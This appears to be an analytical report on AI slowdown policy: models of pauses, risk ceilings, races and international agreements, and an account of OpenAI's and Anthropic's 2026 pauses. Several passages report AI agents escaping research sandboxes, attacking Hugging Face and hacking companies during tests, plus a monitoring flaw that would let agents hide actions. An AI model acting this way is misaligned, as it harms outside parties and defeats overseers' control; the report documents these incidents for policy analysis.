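Anyone who wants research to stop until it is safe has to say what counts as safe. No developer can prove that the risk is zero, so requiring such proof would ban superintelligence forever. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that such a consensus could take a very long time. A government could instead set a maximum acceptable risk, but people on both sides would need to trust its way of measuring that risk.

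| Option | What it restricts | Who checks | What ends the restriction | If nobody knows whether the next model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policing | Whatever each company chooses | The company and its auditor | The company's own decision | Research continues |
| Steering | Funding for dangerous technologies, or their timing | Funders and governments | Protection is ready | Research usually continues, with more money for protection |
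| Pacing | Using new models to build others, and models that fail a checkpoint | Embedded evaluators and regulators | 60 to 90 days, or evidence of safety | Research continues after the wait, but may stop at a checkpoint |
| Shared capability limit | Models beyond an agreed level | Undecided | A milestone in monitoring | Research stops at the limit |
| Compute cap | Chips used for AI research | Inspectors | High confidence that people can build AI safely | Research continues slowly |
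| Inference-only chips | Training of new frontier models | Governments and chip inspectors | About ten years pass | Training stops for about ten years |
| International halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | An international coalition | People can build superintelligence safely | Research stops indefinitely |

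## Models of what a slowdown of AI would achieve

The value of most of these options depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. McAleese guessed that a year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. The AI Futures Project thinks that a good set of safety rules, within the year or so of delay that America's lead allows, could lower it from 75 percent to 40, a reduction that would take about 35 years at McAleese's rate.

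Researchers can still calculate how productive safety research would have to be for a given plan to work, and what happens if it isn't.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could keep two promises at once. A *risk ceiling* caps the hazard of catastrophe in any month. A *development deadline* sets the latest date by which each level of capability must arrive, so that a rival country can't take the lead. The promises conflict because a strict ceiling requires a lot of safety research, and the deadline limits the time for it.

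The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. The leading company normally spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers, and its compute doubles every six months. More capable AI models speed up capability research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model by the same proportion.

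In the AI Futures Project's judgment, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The project also judges that a rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so development may take at most 30 months. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each.

Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The minimum time needed to make it safe enough follows in four steps:

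1. The hazard must fall from 2.82 to 0.0492, or about 57-fold.
2. This takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is about 57.
3. If the company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months, so it could still succeed if safety research were only 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the model assumes.

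Below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises.

The assumed productivity of safety research also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan treats the project's safety rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be for the pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A month of research with the usual 5 percent of compute would have to remove 8.3 percent of the hazard of all later models. Using all the compute for safety research provides 20 times as much compute but makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

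### Learn, then replay

The 17.2 months are a minimum, because a company that spends everything on safety never develops the next model. Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay" that combines safety research with development. For 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken 50 percent of the original compute takes only 12.5 percent. The other 87.5 percent still goes to safety research.

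This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario. Nobody has shown whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

Customers would get nothing from AI for the first 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value they get from it. The loss is this small because AI services become much more valuable later. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years. The model also assumes that the company's compute keeps doubling, though a company without customers would have trouble paying for chips. The real loss would probably be a lot higher unless a government paid for the chips.

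A company could keep both promises and still run a high total risk. If it stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, it would accumulate a hazard of 30 × 0.0492 = 1.48, which means a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

A ceiling can even increase the total risk if the company obeys it by slowing down just enough each month. Suppose safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent. The company then falls 52 months behind its original schedule, and the total risk rises to 95 percent, because a modest hazard adds up over so many months. By contrast, a rule that fixes how much compute goes to each use causes the same delay however productive safety research is, but nobody knows in advance how much risk will remain.

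The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. At the start, a one-month pause spent on ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or about 0.115, while waiting adds only 0.002. That lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 72 percent. After month 15.9, the same pause does more harm than good, because the model already in use is dangerous and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

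Bostrom advises hurrying towards AGI and pausing there, on the assumption that safety research becomes much more productive once the system exists. In Gan's model, even a tripling of productivity makes a later pause better only if half of the early knowledge also stops working on the strongest models. The best time to start a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, and the risk is 27 percent instead of 30. Bostrom assumes a bigger burst of progress, so his advice could still be right, but a modest improvement in research isn't enough to justify it.

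### Overhang

Companies keep adding chips while research is paused, which creates an overhang. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a 12-month pause at the start, a company that returns to its usual division of compute has four times as many chips and does research twice as fast. It reaches the final level only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause.

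A pause followed by faster development can lower the total risk even if nobody learns anything about safety. The company spends 12 extra months with its weakest and least dangerous model, then passes through the more dangerous levels faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster development subtracts 0.201, so the risk falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. If the pause starts later, the model in use during it is more dangerous. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and starting it at month 15 raises the risk by almost 8 percentage points.

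This benefit depends on steps not becoming riskier when development is faster, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner have pointed out that they may. Steps contribute 0.69 of the original hazard, which is half the total. The early pause reduces the total by 0.17, so a 25 percent rise in step risk would cancel the gain. After the pause, the company moves through each level 1.35 to 2 times as fast as it otherwise would. If step risk rose in proportion to speed, the pause would do more harm than good.

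That calculation assumes that safety research is useless, and a pause in which researchers learned a lot could still be worth it. But the calculation is a good reason to limit what companies do with their spare compute when a pause ends. Learn-then-replay does this by putting the spare compute into safety research and keeping development at its original speed.

### How long particular rules would delay AI

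The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much time some milder measures would buy. Lifland reports the median estimates, all of which are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

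By contrast, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model.

The estimates for the longer waiting period are generous because they assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Amodei's proposal doesn't.

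By a rough calculation, two extra months of research at the rate Gan assumes would remove about 16 percent of the later hazard and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 69 percent, ignoring any danger during the delay itself. If McAleese's guess is closer to the truth, the same two months would lower the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. Three extra days would lower it very little in either case.

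### Races between companies

These models leave out why a company might refuse to slow down. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5 percent, so each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. If only one cuts corners on safety, it wins 80 percent of the time and the risk is 15 percent, so it can expect 68 and its rival 17. If both cut corners, the risk is 25 percent and each can expect 37.5. Whatever its rival does, each company can expect more by cutting corners, even though both would be better off if neither did.

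*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues, 2026) both model a race between developers. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers in both models make a single decision, and the wish to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

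Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can adjust their speed at any time, since real companies can react to what a rival is doing. Safety improves at a fixed rate. If the leading company's models get ahead of safety, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race when this hazard is low. When it is high, each holds back to protect its own future profits, even without a law or agreement. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do.

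The hazard may have to be quite high before companies want to slow down. Suppose each company's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and safety improves at half the speed of a full race. Keeping pace with safety then limits profit growth to 5 percent a year. In the model, both companies do better by racing unless the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. That rate means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a decade, which almost nobody outside the companies would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also took the public's losses into account. Strict liability could have that effect, at least for disasters after which someone is still alive to sue.

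Faster safety research also makes restraint more likely, though it doesn't rule out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can use a new model internally for months before anyone else learns of it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another reason to let outside evaluators see internal models.

### Agreements between countries

Countries face a similar problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, partly because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage and cooperation would be less dangerous. But each country would still want to know that the other wasn't cheating.

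Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a pause between two countries could last. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

However, both countries' compute keeps growing while they obey the agreement. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

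Gan then gives each country invented payoffs to see when it would cheat. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating no longer benefits a country if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This is encouraging, because inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect to deter cheating. But at 32 percent, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

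As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that 32 percent. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

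All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, let alone the decades that Scher and colleagues consider possible. But catch-up time falls in this model only because compute grows, so it would stay at 12 months if both countries also stopped adding compute. That favours restrictions on chip production over promises not to train new models.

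An agreement is harder between countries that are nearly equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. With the original monitoring costs, the two countries couldn't sustain an agreement.

The benefits of a pause also depend heavily on when the danger ends. If the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the final level, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone from the other's, a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk to 29 percent, and a 24-month pause by both lowers it to 7 percent. If each country instead stays dangerous until it finishes its own development, a race leads to catastrophe 99 percent of the time, and a 24-month pause by both lowers the risk only to 79 percent.

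Some domestic rules backfire when a foreign rival keeps racing. If the leader slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling, the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent, because most of the delay comes near the end, when models are most dangerous and the rival has time to catch up. Allocating 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety research throughout lowers the global risk to 41 percent. Both figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes.

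### Which results survive other assumptions

Gan reruns the calculations with development that takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, with different assumptions about rivals, and with ten versions of how safety research works. In some of these versions, safety research is less productive than originally assumed, and in others its results partly stop working on stronger models. The table gives the main results.

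| Original result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|
| No policy works if productivity is below 0.57 | Development takes 36 months | The minimum falls to 0.50 |
| Learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 0.69 | Half of early safety knowledge stops working on the strongest models | It needs 1.07 |
| Learn-then-replay costs 13% of five-year service value | Development takes 36 months | It costs 43% |
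| A 12-month pause for safety research lowers the risk by 55 points | Ten versions of safety research | It lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points |
| A ceiling that a company meets by slowing down lowers the risk by 10 points | Ten versions of safety research | Anything from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |
| An agreement lasts 18.9 months | Other monitoring costs and more equal rivals | From no agreement to 31.8 months |

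The minimum productivity of 0.57 also stays the same if the full-speed risk is 5 percent instead of 75, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0018. Someone who started with a 5 percent risk and kept the original ceiling would find it much easier to stay below it.

Pausing early and using the time for safety research lowers the risk in all ten versions. This is the result that holds up best, although none of the versions assumes that safety research is useless. Slowing down late lowers the risk much less reliably. As long as compute keeps growing, catch-up time also shrinks during an agreement in every case where the leader has any time to respond at the start.

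The exact dates and percentages are much less reliable. For example, the 18.9-month figure depends on invented payoffs with fairly mild risks. When Gan uses the risks from the main scenario instead, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart its own research, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't believable.

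Better measurements of safety research would make a slowdown easier to plan and reduce the loss it causes. If a government could rule out productivity below the assumed value, instead of allowing for values as low as 0.69, the lowest-loss version of Gan's learn-then-replay would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers could then have 39 percent of the compute while development resumed, and the five-year loss would fall from 13 percent to 4.1 percent.

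## What happened when AI developers were asked to slow down

People have been asking AI developers to slow down since 2023, and some companies eventually stopped part of their work. The longest delay to a training run that a leading developer has announced is "at least six weeks". By comparison, Gan's learn-then-replay policy starts with 12 months in which a company does only safety research.

### Letters and a withdrawn promise

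In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way others could verify. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

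No major developer followed the call for a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, so a pause might not have disrupted its work much, but he didn't commit to one. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about alignment. He may be right, but the letter also asked developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, which didn't require stronger models. Developers still lack such protocols. In November 2026, NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI had complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

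The institute's October 2025 statement called for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. No government imposed the ban, and no leading developer gave up the goal of building superintelligence.

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough for its next models. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

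Kaplan has a point, since one company's pause may only change which company leads. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and a company in a race nearly always has a competitor close behind. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Voluntary commitments can help bring about such laws even if companies sometimes break them, because lawmakers can copy a practice that several companies have already tried.

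In June 2026, Anthropic called for a pause mechanism that would bind its competitors as well as itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, developers would use it if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic loosely modeled the mechanism on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine.

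A month later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title. Employees have leverage that outside signatories lack, because the companies need them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced what the companies did next.

### OpenAI's pauses

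Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

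Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued during the pause. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the pause, so the pause probably delayed its best model by a few weeks.

OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and to monitor its models more closely. The company expects staff to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. That may be a larger sacrifice than the two weeks, because OpenAI has to keep using that compute for monitoring.

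These measures didn't prevent another escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this only three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

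During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training. This is the best evidence from any of these cases that a pause improved safety, but it concerns containment, and OpenAI hasn't shown that its models became less inclined to break out.

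Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

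KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so it gave up sales that might have recovered the cost. But withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself stop a company from using it for research.

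### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

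Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

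The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. He says the company may lengthen the wait.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that openly downloadable models are about four months behind. Six weeks would be about a third of that lead.

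Anthropic can afford a delay of this length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's share prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A delay of six months or more would be much riskier. Yeni Şafak reports that over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for even if sales fall.

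OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence the same day, but didn't stop any work and wrote that continuing to build smarter AI is "imperative". In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cites what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. It also promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, which would let outsiders roughly track its progress.

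| Case | Who slowed down | What stopped | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No major developer | Nothing | – | – |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No major developer | Nothing | – | – |
| First pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Mostly OpenAI |
| Second pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Mostly OpenAI |
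| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | The planned public release | No end date announced in September | Anyone, for the release |
| Pretraining delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | One pretraining run | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators |
| Waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days for each model | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators |

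### Other developers and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't stop at the same time, and their competitors mostly continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Customers could therefore switch to a new model while OpenAI was making repairs. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic or Google sped up, since both had presumably trained these models earlier.

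Google and Meta had accidents similar to OpenAI's. KTVU reports that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May and that Meta's Muse hacked another. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, but he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but this doesn't slow work on the next model. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but xAI doesn't appear to have announced a pause. The leading Chinese developers don't appear to have announced one either.

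The American government hasn't required anyone to slow down. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord he and six companies signed that month is voluntary. This could change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and says calls for new restrictions are growing. Congress is also debating whether federal law should override the laws of the states, which have passed most of the rules so far.

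China's response has been mixed. The Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as a way to preserve American dominance, but after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to talks on AI. Amodei welcomes the incident hotline that the White House set up with China. It could help both countries respond to an accident, but it doesn't commit either to slower research.

A single company can survive delaying a training run, at least for a few weeks. Nobody has tested whether a slowdown across all the leading companies would hold, because most of them have never joined one.

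### Whether the delay was real

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Anthropic's announcement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models. If so, the "delay" would be part of its normal cycle, because it would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

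The delay wasn't news to investors either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is dated 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in the prospectus that it had put off pretraining a frontier model. The earlier disclosure makes the essay look more like publicity, but it also makes the delay more believable, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did postpone something.

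EconoTimes's account of the delay mentions only protection against theft, while Amodei's also mentions alignment. Protecting the weights keeps criminals and rival governments from copying a dangerous model, and it also protects Anthropic's lead, but it does little to stop the model from misbehaving. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the time went into alignment, so it is hard to judge whether the delay reduced the risk of losing control.

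The 14-day rule is even harder to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as that. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could probably see when a training run began and which projects used a new model. They would need permission to publish what they saw, since a private check wouldn't reassure rivals or governments. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible for a secret training run, but less so for a dispute about whether one experiment counted as safety research.

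### Whether the companies gain

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, so investors didn't treat six weeks as a disaster. But the essay may explain only a small part of the rise. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were up only about 7 percent in the morning, and that the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes at the close, which forces some funds to buy it.

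Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and financing. The September essay came 10 days before Claude Opus 5.5, and the November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This is weak evidence because Anthropic had many launches and financial events that autumn. Of the 91 days from 1 September to 30 November, 70 fell within 11 days of Opus 5.5, the prospectus, the November models or the stock market listing. An essay published on a random day would therefore have had a 77 percent chance of being that close to one of them.

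There is better evidence that Anthropic has sometimes given something up. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei thinks the company lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead as a result. Outsiders could at least see that the model wasn't on general sale. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful competitors.

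Rules that leading companies propose might still keep new competitors out. A company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests and embedded evaluators, but a start-up has a much smaller budget. Amodei's proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so a start-up could avoid these expenses until it had nearly caught up. A shared limit on capability could even help the start-up, because the leaders would have to wait at the limit while others approached. The objection is therefore stronger against expensive testing requirements than against a limit on capability.

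Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better reason for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported on by Politico in October, that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic soon said it would change that part, and Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. Congress should probably judge the company by the bill it supports next.

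### Whether the steps are too small

If the AI Futures Project is right that a six-week delay to one pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic has gained very little time for safety. It would also have lost very little of its lead, because the research that continues during the delay both brings dangerous capabilities closer and keeps the company competitive. Amodei can't easily call the delay a great sacrifice unless it also slows his company's progress considerably.

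His defenders can say that the delay comes with other measures. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is moving researchers from capability work to safety. He also defends its refusal to stop alone. He supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 percent if a less careful company does. On those numbers, the risk of a bad outcome doubles from 20 to 40 percent if Anthropic's withdrawal just hands the lead to that company.

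That argument depends on Anthropic being much more careful than its competitors, and on a pause having no influence on them. Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic is so careful. He reads its prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the process the 14-day rule is supposed to slow. OpenAI's leaders could also make Dearnaley's argument about their own company, and if both companies believe it, neither will stop for long unless the other does.
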